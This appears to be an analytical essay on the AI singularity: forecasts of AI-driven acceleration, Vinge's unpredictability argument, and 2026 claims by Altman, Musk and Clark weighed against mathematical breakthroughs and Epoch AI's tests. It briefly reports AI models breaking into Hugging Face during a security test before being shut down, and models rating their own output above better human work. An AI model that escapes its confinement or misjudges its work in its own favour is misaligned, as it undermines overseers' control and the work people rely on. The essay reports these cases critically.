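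Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even more labour is needed. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and she notes that the company's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

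The figure of ten comes from the model, not from measurement. If chips or experiments contribute less than Cotra assumes, the required figure is smaller. Staff reports are weak support because people judge their own productivity badly. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that did not rely on self-reports. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training program, and METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up over working without AI is probably larger, since both groups used AI. But the experiment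 was a pilot on one task with a clear measure of success, the kind of task on which AI helps most.

### From a speed-up to a blow-up date

These measurements are good evidence that AI now contributes to its own improvement, the loop Good described in 1965, though people are still part of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that no system can yet design and build its successor alone.

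A feedback loop can double the pace of progress without becoming the chain reaction Yudkowsky describes. If each improvement people make leads, through better AI tools, to half an improvement more, which leads to a quarter more, and so on, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2. Progress then stays twice as fast as it would be without the loop.

Further progress depends on how the speed-up changes as AI improves. If one unit of progress is what the company used to achieve in a year, it now achieves two units a year. The table shows total further progress under three rules that all start from that speed.

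| Rule | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays at 2 units a year | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Each unit of progress adds 1 to the speed | 1.3 | 3.4 | 12.8 |
| Each unit of progress doubles the speed | 1.7 | infinite | infinite |

If each unit multiplies capability by a fixed factor, capability grows exponentially under the rule in the top row, grows double exponentially under the middle one, and becomes infinite after about nine months under the bottom one. We can't tell which rule applies by measuring today's speed. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration compounds, somewhat as in the bottom row. Lorica and Mowshowitz both report that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

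The bottom row also assumes that generation times can shrink towards zero, but training runs, experiments and chip production all take time. Ord separates improvements in efficiency from improvements in intelligence. Several recent economic models describe software that lets the same chips do the work of more and more AI researchers. In such a model, the amount of research labour can blow up even if no individual machine becomes more intelligent.

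To learn which rule applies, METR or someone else would have to repeat the measurement as models improve. The loop is weak if the pace stays at about 2 over the next two units of progress at Anthropic, and compounding if the pace rises to 4 and then to 8. Because the uncertainty around the present estimate runs from 1.3 to 3, one more measurement would probably not settle the question.

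## Dated forecasts and the claim of unpredictability

Many people have given dates for the singularity, although nobody yet knows which growth rule AI development is following. Vinge gave one in the same essay that described "an opaque wall across the future". An event can be forecastable in one respect and unpredictable in another, because when it will happen, what will happen at that moment, and what the world will be like afterwards are separate questions. A midwife can predict a birth to within a few weeks without knowing what career the child will have. Conversely, an engineer can describe how a valley would flood if a dam burst without knowing whether the dam will ever burst.

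In this section, "the event" is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, as Vinge meant it, and "unpredictability" is the prediction horizon he expected to follow. Vinge was most definite about the timing and more tentative about the event itself. He thought it would probably unfold faster than any earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off, perhaps while they were adjusting a few parameters. He could describe the world a month or two later only by analogy to the rise of humankind.

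### The argument for a wall

Vinge's case for the wall can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology will soon produce minds more intelligent than human ones.
2. Those minds will then drive events.
3. People cannot foresee what a more intelligent mind will do.
4. Therefore people cannot foresee events beyond the near future.

The word "soon" in the first premise is a forecast. Without it, the wall could be a million years away, where science-fiction writers once placed it. The argument for unpredictability therefore depends on at least one correct prediction, and evidence against Vinge's date would also be evidence against a wall in the near future.

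In 1998 Robin Hanson organised a debate about the other two premises. He invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good, and 13 did, though Good did not (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits.

The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman minds would drive everything that people care about. He noted that very intelligent people often have no interest in power, and that humans have never displaced bacteria, which mostly live in niches humans don't want. Vinge agreed that humans and superhuman minds might coexist, and added that people might not even recognise the superhuman ones as intelligent. But he worried that some lesser superhumans would stay in human territory. If Nielsen was right, the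 singularity would make only part of the future unpredictable, and much of ordinary life might remain as predictable as before.

Most of the debate was about the third premise. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. The programmer Hal Finney replied that even an insect can predict some human behaviour. A butterfly has a crude built-in model of the world in which a human is a large animal to avoid, and this is partly correct, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have prospered by living close to humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict superhuman behaviour in simple terms without understanding the thinking behind it.

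Finney's example supports a more limited conclusion than it seems to. A butterfly's model covers the kinds of encounter its ancestors survived, but not insecticide or the ploughing of a meadow, which kill far more butterflies than nets do. Similarly, people might predict a superhuman mind's routine behaviour but miss the inventions that mattered most to them.

Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison. A goldfish cannot understand humans because it cannot think abstractly at all, whereas humans have general language and can reason about minds very unlike their own. He thought people could understand a more capable mind if someone explained it in enough detail, though perhaps slowly. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson expected the future to become gradually less certain the further ahead people look, as it always has, with no sharp cutoff.

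Economics and natural selection offer another way to make predictions. If many minds compete for limited energy and materials, those that gain and reinvest resources most effectively will become more common, whatever they think about. Finney cited Hanson's argument from selection as an example of the simple reasoning that people could still do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed that competition would make some behaviour predictable, but suspected that there might not be several independent competitors. A superintelligence with no rivals would not face this selection, so the prediction depends on how many such minds there are.

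### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess shows how an outcome can be predictable when the actions that lead to it are not. A spectator who could predict every move of a much stronger player could play just as well, so the moves must be partly unpredictable to her. But she can still predict who will win. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

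1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The stronger player's expected score is 0.64 with a 100-point lead, 0.91 with 400 points and 0.99 with 800. As the gap widens, a weak player finds the moves harder to guess and the result easier. Greater intelligence can therefore make some parts of the future more predictable.

The prediction works because the spectator knows the rules and knows that both players want to win. If the stronger player were a parent who wanted to encourage a child, the spectator might predict the wrong winner. To make a similar prediction about a superhuman mind, people would have to know what it was trying to achieve, and it might also discover options that nobody had thought of. The prediction is also of limited use to the weaker player, who learns that he will lose but not how to prevent it.

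Bostrom thought people might know a superintelligence's goals because they would choose them. If its creators made no serious mistake, the world would gradually move towards whatever the values they gave it favoured. Forecasters could then predict the broad outcome from the values of the people likely to build it. Vinge had argued in 1993 that rules strict enough to control such a mind would also make it less capable, so competition would favour minds without them. How predictable the aftermath is therefore depends partly on whether people can control the machines' goals.

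### What Vinge conceded

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that humans could understand higher minds in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the unpredictability claim, but he defended only a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He had also come to find Hanson's picture more plausible. The self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with vast unconscious processes giving it extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge said that if the transition was slow, speculating about such minds would be a matter of life and death, which would make no sense if people could learn nothing about them in advance.

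Another participant, Michael Lorrey, argued that the singularity was a horizon that people would never reach. As technology made them more intelligent, they would see further ahead, so the part they couldn't understand would always be in the future. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would experience it this way. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and the person looking back afterward might not be the same one.

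The milder claim, that the future gradually becomes harder to understand, removes the contradiction in forecasting a singularity. But if it is right, there may be no date at which prediction fails. Forecasts would get worse over a period, at different rates for different subjects.

Hanson accepted the milder claim. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, a message he sent during the discussion, he wrote that the real disagreement was about speed. He said most thoughtful people would agree that superhuman machines might transform the world beyond recognition over a billion years, whereas Vinge thought this was likely within a few years of their arrival. Hanson took Vinge's reason to be that progress speeds up when the minds behind it run faster. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers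 had become vastly faster over the twentieth century with little effect on the rate of progress.

Finney answered that computers might have little effect until their total power was comparable to that of human brains, and a large effect after that. The two views led to the same predictions in 1998. By late 2026 faster computers had contributed to a measurable acceleration in AI research, as one would expect from Finney's answer. But world economic growth, Hanson's proposed measure, had not sped up.

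### How the dates have fared

The table shows the best-known dates and how they stand in December 2026.

| Forecast | What it mainly rested on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not by 2000 | Judgement about computers and neural networks | Missed |
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | The trend in computer hardware | Four years left |
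| Kurzweil: human-level AI in 2029 | Hardware trends and progress in understanding the brain | Three years left |
| Kurzweil: the singularity in 2045 | The date when hardware would reach a chosen level | Open, but hardware is far behind |

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to need a very large artificial neural network. This part of his forecast has held up well, since all leading AI systems are now neural networks, but the machine was not built by the date he gave. However, "more probable than not" could mean a probability of only 51%, and forecasters who give such odds should be wrong almost half the time. One miss is therefore weak evidence against Good's judgement. It is better evidence that his reasoning could not support a date, because the idea of an intelligence explosion does not indicate how long people will take to build the first machine.

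Vinge gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. His forecast expires at the end of 2030, unlike a forecast of "within thirty years", which people can keep repeating indefinitely. His window is close to Moravec's estimate, which most participants at the 1992 workshop accepted, that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge also expected the software to be difficult, and thought self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain.

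Vinge was right that the event would not come before his window began, and the window has not yet ended. Because the window spans 26 years, the event's arrival by 2030 would support his general expectation more than the hardware argument behind it.

Some of Vinge's other forecasts are easier to check. In 1998 he described a future without a singularity, in which the effectiveness of software could rise only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of hardware power would add the same amount of effectiveness. Attempts to build very complex systems would keep failing. He suggested watching how people built their largest systems. If they kept to conventional software engineering, he would bet on this disappointing future. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, a singularity was likely. In that case, the most powerful systems might best be described in biological terms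 in ten or fifteen years (2008 to 2013).

Vinge's forecast was impressive on both method and timing. Neural networks, which developers train instead of programming line by line, took over image recognition from about 2012 and later most of AI. He also listed persistent technological unemployment as a symptom of the approaching singularity, but that has not appeared on a large scale.

### Kurzweil's record

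Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has a formal test. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet him that no machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by the end of 2029. Three judges will each interview every contestant for two hours. Machines can already pass shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges who talked to a person and a machine for five minutes picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The bet's test covers only conversation, so a machine could pass it and still fall short of human-level ability in other ways.

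The date of 2045 looks much weaker when judged by Kurzweil's own hardware calculation, which requires computing power per dollar to rise a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is about 30 doublings in roughly 13 years, or one every five months. At the two-year doubling time that Epoch AI measured for machine-learning chips, 30 doublings would take 60 years. Kurzweil expected AI to speed up hardware progress, so his target could still be met, but ordinary hardware trends probably won't reach it by 2045.

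Kurzweil's supporters often point to his record on nearer predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he scored 147 of his own predictions for 2009, judging 78% entirely correct and another 8% essentially correct, meaning off by only a year or two. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers score the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In the results, which he published on LessWrong in 2013, they rated only about 42% true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, about a quarter were rated true or weakly true and more than half outright false.

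Much of the gap between 86% and 42% probably comes from vague wording. If someone predicts that people will commonly use a device, a generous judge may count the prediction as correct if shops sell it, while a strict one asks how many people own it. The two exercises also covered different sets of predictions. Armstrong's method is better because people seldom judge their own forecasts strictly, but neither exercise measured how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster who says computers will get smaller deserves less credit than one who names an unexpected invention.

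Some of the missed forecasts came true later than predicted. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to form relationships with automated personalities, as companions and teachers. Volunteers could reasonably have doubted this in 2020, but by 2026 it was commonplace. This supports his forecasts of what technology will do, but not his dates. Accuracy also fell from 42% for forecasts ten years ahead to a quarter for those twenty years ahead, as one would expect from ordinary limits on foresight.

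### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Current forecasters mostly predict when AI will reach specific levels of ability, without using the word "singularity". The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but later added a note that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 15% chance in each of 2028 and 2029, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total chance doesn't reach 50%, the median, until the end of 2029.

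The group's next milestone was an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier.

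The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

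The new dates come from several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
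| Run the group's earlier model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The results are fairly close together, but they aren't independent. METR's October assessment of Anthropic was the biggest influence on the new forecasts, and the range around its central estimate is wide. Lifland and colleagues infer from that assessment that AI assistance alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, there had been less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. The date of February 2027 therefore comes from runs that had been very unlikely under the model. The group investigated why its model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

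The February date also moves later if the model has to match an estimate that AI assistance made progress about 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although the group calls for a pause. Like von Foerster's 1960 forecast, theirs is both a prediction and a conditional warning.

A broader panel gave much later dates for a milestone that is in most respects easier. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the typical expert and the typical superforecaster both expected it around the middle of the century.

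The panel answered before METR's assessment and most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs, which may explain part of the gap. The wording also matters, because one occupation that is hard to automate can delay a milestone that includes "every" occupation. But the difference of about twenty years also reflects a disagreement about method. The AI Futures Project extends recent trends and adds feedback from AI research, while a forecaster who starts from the history of earlier technologies will expect delays that those trends don't show.

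### Who has been right recently

The cautious forecasters have done worse on short-range questions about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts included his own, made for a Forecasting Research Institute panel he joined in August 2025.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
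| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most panellists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
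| An unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd predicted faster progress than most other panellists on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen months. Todd estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the "AI 2027" scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. The leading company's revenue, however, was well ahead of the scenario.

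These results are less independent than they look in the table. If the same improvement in AI raised scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks, a forecaster who missed it would get all three wrong. The results also cover only eighteen months, during which progress happened to speed up. Someone who tends to predict fast progress would look accurate over such a period but not over a slow one.

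The mathematics forecast failed for a different reason from the others. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly. He also misjudged what AI would be able to do at a given score, because he expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas.

### From a trend to a turning point

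To use a trend to predict when a turning point will come, a forecaster has to know how fast the trend will advance, what level it must reach to produce the turning point, and how the turning point will affect the rest of the world. Success in predicting benchmark scores is direct evidence only that forecasters can do the first. Von Foerster's population curve stayed fairly accurate for more than thirty years, but the turning point predicted from it did not happen.

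Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's original model used the time horizon to predict when AI could replace human programmers, but that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that ability, or whether any finite one does. The group has since tried to anchor the model to programmers' productivity and company revenue, which are closer to what it wants to predict, but it still has to choose the level at which humans become unnecessary.

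The next table shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It starts from METR's estimate of a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 and gives the year in which the horizon would reach each of three possible thresholds, using METR's recent doubling time and its older one. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2027 | 2028 |
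| One working year | 2028 | 2030 |
| One hundred working years | 2030 | 2034 |

The highest threshold is 1,200 times the lowest, but at the faster rate it is reached only about three years later. This is an argument for taking trend-based forecasts seriously, because on an exponential curve even a large error in the required level moves the date by only a few years. But the argument fails if the event also depends on an ability that longer horizons don't bring, such as continual learning.

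AI's effect on the world is even harder to forecast. In Todd's comparison, AI ability advanced much faster than expected, while GDP and employment were about what most forecasters had predicted. Had the forecasters known the benchmark scores in advance, some might well have predicted larger economic effects and been wrong. Better predictions of test scores are therefore unlikely, on their own, to settle the disagreement about what follows superhuman AI.

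Todd traces many of his own recent errors to avoidable mistakes, so the recent errors do not show that forecasters have reached Vinge's wall either. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as comparable to a rise from 2% to 4%, but the second is a doubling and is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

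## Claims that the singularity has already begun

Forecasters who publish dates for superhuman AI still put it in the future. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, released on 27 November 2026. Kokotajlo gave a chance above 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave around 20%. In the same week, Elon Musk and several commentators were saying that the singularity had already begun.

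### Who says so, and on what grounds

In June 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His main reason was that AI had started to help build AI. He said scientists were already reporting that it made them two or three times more productive, and he expected better tools to help them make still better ones. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but granted that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help.

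Altman was therefore using "singularity" to mean accelerating change, together with the first stage of an intelligence explosion. But he also wrote that technological progress is exponential, that it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and that "it's one smooth curve". An exponential curve has no special point, so no point on it corresponds to an event horizon. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly calls Altman's essay self-contradictory and notes that it never defines the term.

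Altman can't have used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction, because his essay contains predictions. He correctly predicted that 2026 would bring "systems that can figure out novel insights".

Altman went further in an interview that the podcast "Relentless" released on 25 July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, reports that he explained this was the moment he and others used to discuss, not very seriously, over lunch. In these remarks Altman gave an impression and named no curve, measurement or event that separated July 2026 from the months before it.

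Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has announced the singularity several times:

- He posted "We have entered the Singularity" on 4 January 2026, the date that the blog Pa Rock's Ramble (2026) gives.
- On a podcast that LaPresse (2026) reported three days later, he called it "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon".
- At the end of January he was reacting to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, when he wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported.
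- In late July he wrote "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity", which Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes.
- On 22 November he wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." A forum post, srmanuel (2026), in *Welcome to the Singularity*, records this and a second welcome on the same day, for a version of Tesla's driving software that was supposedly 25 times safer.

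These posts mix all three senses of the term. A point of no return suggests a horizon, superintelligence suggests an explosion, and safer driving software is ordinary improvement. Musk had already announced the crossing in January, so his November posts are not evidence that anything crossed a threshold that month. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when that prediction failed.

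EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* reports one definite criterion from Musk, who considers a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, enough to show superintelligence. The article treats the hypothesis as unresolved, but a proof had appeared on 20 November. The November claim is therefore right by his own test. However, the test covers one achievement in one field, while Musk's claim is about intelligence in general.

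Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made the most careful case. In a lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, published as Clark (2026), *Import AI 477*, he said, "The singularity is here." He defined it as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. This definition describes accelerating change, with a loose threshold set by human understanding. As evidence, he said that AI systems had supplied core insights for long-standing mathematical problems, that researchers had used AI to design viruses and find candidate drugs, and that AI could increasingly operate laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

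Commentators in late November also argued mostly from events. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", but that this is not yet a "post-human Singularity" because people still set the research agenda. The threshold it describes is a faster pace of discovery. Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) is closer to Good's idea. It argues that AI now produces new knowledge, that some of this knowledge helps people build better AI, and that "singularity" always meant this loop.

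Other company leaders have stopped short of saying that the threshold has been crossed. Axios quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying that humanity is "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential". All these people gain if investors believe that AI is about to transform the world. They also see models before anyone else does, so their impressions may be informative, but outsiders can't tell how much.

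### The mathematical results of 2026

The best evidence that a threshold has been crossed comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a LessWrong post, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before the post, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate was about sixteen times the record and more than sixty times the earlier average.

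djbinder checked the top 300 problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results that people had found over the previous decade. So on these problems, AI did not mostly find counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching widely.

The most famous of the solved problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in about six weeks with the company's model Claude. According to VentureBeat, the proof first appeared as roughly 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that two classes of algebraic computation, VP and VNP, are different, a question Leslie Valiant had raised in 1979.

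Musk's last statement of the month concerned a less careful count. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *AI奇点已经到来？* (2026) describes a video that counts mathematical problems solved since 1880. The total reached 333 by 26 November, including 149 solved in 2026. When someone reposted the video and asked whether humanity had entered the singularity, Musk replied "Yes."

Although he is optimistic about automated proof, the AI researcher François Chollet called the video ignorant because it counts solved problems and ignores new theories. During the period it covers, people created axiomatic set theory, category theory, algebraic topology, game theory and information theory. These gave mathematicians new questions and new ways to think, but none of them appears as a solution to a listed problem.

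Chollet's objection also applies to djbinder's list, but less strongly, because papers tend to mention a problem often when much depends on it. For example, many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and its proof made all of them unconditional. But the list shows only that AI can answer questions mathematicians already considered important, not whether it can ask equally good ones.

Such counts also depend heavily on what the compiler accepts as a problem. 机器之心 reports that AI agents on the platform Left to Solve resolved 909 of more than 60,000 open problems in two days. Few people would consider that a greater achievement than the 32 on djbinder's list.

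A list of 100 problems can also run out. At the pace of the last six months, the remaining 68 would be solved in about thirteen months, though they may be the hardest. The curve of solved problems will therefore flatten soon even if AI keeps improving, and its steep part doesn't show whether progress in mathematics as a whole is exponential, hyperbolic or a single jump.

Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other sciences, because a program can check a proof within days and nobody has to build an apparatus first. The OpenAI researcher Venkatesa Chandrasekaran used the model GPT-6 Astra to develop a proposed quantum theory of gravity, which other physicists dispute. A proof checker cannot test whether the theory describes nature. Nathaniel Craig used the same model to work on a long-standing problem in defining the standard theory of particles on a grid of points. He called the result "far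 more an answer in principle than an answer in practice", according to VentureBeat.

Bauschard's loop depends on mathematical results that make AI better. His clearest candidate is OpenAI's October proof about matrix multiplication, the basic operation in neural networks. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes a number of steps that grows as a power of n, and the proof lowers the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25. For n = 10,000, that would reduce the work by a factor of about three if nothing else changed. But engineers don't use the methods that held earlier records, because they have so much overhead that they save work only for matrices far bigger than any computer can handle. The lower exponent is a major theoretical advance, but it may not make training any cheaper.

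### Work that the same models do badly

Epoch AI published contrary evidence in the same month as these proofs. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

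Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Differences in how easily work can be checked probably explain much of why models of one generation can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fall short of an ordinary researcher's standard. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If a reliable checker picks out any correct attempt, 500 independent attempts give a better than 99% chance of success. Without a checker, the model has to judge its own work, so extra attempts help only as far as its judgement is good, and a model that prefers its own output to better work judges badly. Proofs can be checked reliably, so a model can make many attempts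 at one and benefit from them. A report on AI trends has no such checker, so the quality of the first judgement matters much more.

Epoch's test has limits too. It covers one small organisation's work, Epoch's own staff set the standard and did the grading, and models, which averaged 82%, might pass within only a generation or two. It is therefore weak evidence that machines will remain below the standard. But it counts heavily against the claim that they have already passed human ability in all areas, since Epoch's analysts are skilled professionals and not the best minds alive.

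### Judging the claim by Vinge's criterion

Clark supports his lecture with a sentence from Vinge's 1993 essay: "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will be much more rapid." This describes 2026 only if a greater-than-human intelligence exists and is what drives progress.

There is a good case that both conditions hold in mathematics, at least in part. One of Vinge's four routes was a link between a person and a computer so close that the pair counts as superhuman. Alpöge and Claude settled in six weeks a question that mathematicians had failed to settle in 167 years. Bauschard also describes Cogentic, a Google system of AI agents that produced six papers, posted in one day, with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt.

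Whether AI drives this progress depends on what "drives" means. VentureBeat points out that people still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and interpret the answers. Without AI, problems on djbinder's list would presumably go back to being solved at about one a year. The agents could work through lists of existing problems without people, but somebody would have to write the next list. Judged by what would be lost without each, AI is now the main driver of solving problems in mathematics, though it is still mainly people who decide which problems are worth solving.

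The criterion is much further from being met outside mathematics. Epoch's result shows that the models do not exceed human ability on ordinary research work. Marcus listed ten things that an AI as good as the best human experts should be able to do, taken from a bet he had made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and judged that current AI could do at most two. He was writing in the summer, before the autumn's proofs, so the count may have risen, but it would have to rise a long way to meet Good's definition.

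Designing AI is the activity that matters most for an intelligence explosion. The measured speed-up at Anthropic suggests that AI now contributes a great deal to that work, but Axios notes that people still select the goals, validate the results and run the computing infrastructure. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Nick Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He thinks current models lack continual learning, and compares working with one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

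The business scholars Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) give a stronger version of this objection in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They argue that today's systems can't improve themselves, because training fixes a model's internal settings and using the model doesn't change them. The models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an OpenAI security test in July were identical afterwards. This is true, but Good's loop only requires a machine that designs a better successor, and a model with fixed settings could do that. Their observation that people still start every round of training and engineering is more serious, because it means the loop would stop if people did.

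Riemer and Peter also reject the idea that machines could "surpass" people, because, they argue, intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. AI exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. If they are right, nobody should expect a particular date on which machines overtake humanity. Machines could still pass people on one task after another until few were left, and that would fit Vinge's description of the singularity even if nobody agreed on when it happened.

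The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence for a singularity in any sense. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI would be one part of a singularity, and the other would be an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

### The event-horizon analogy

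Altman, Musk and Clark have all used the image of an event horizon, which gives them an answer to the objection that life in 2026 looks normal. In a Business Insider interview quoted by The Week, Bostrom explains that someone falling into a black hole crosses the horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe, yet "everything still seems the same as before."

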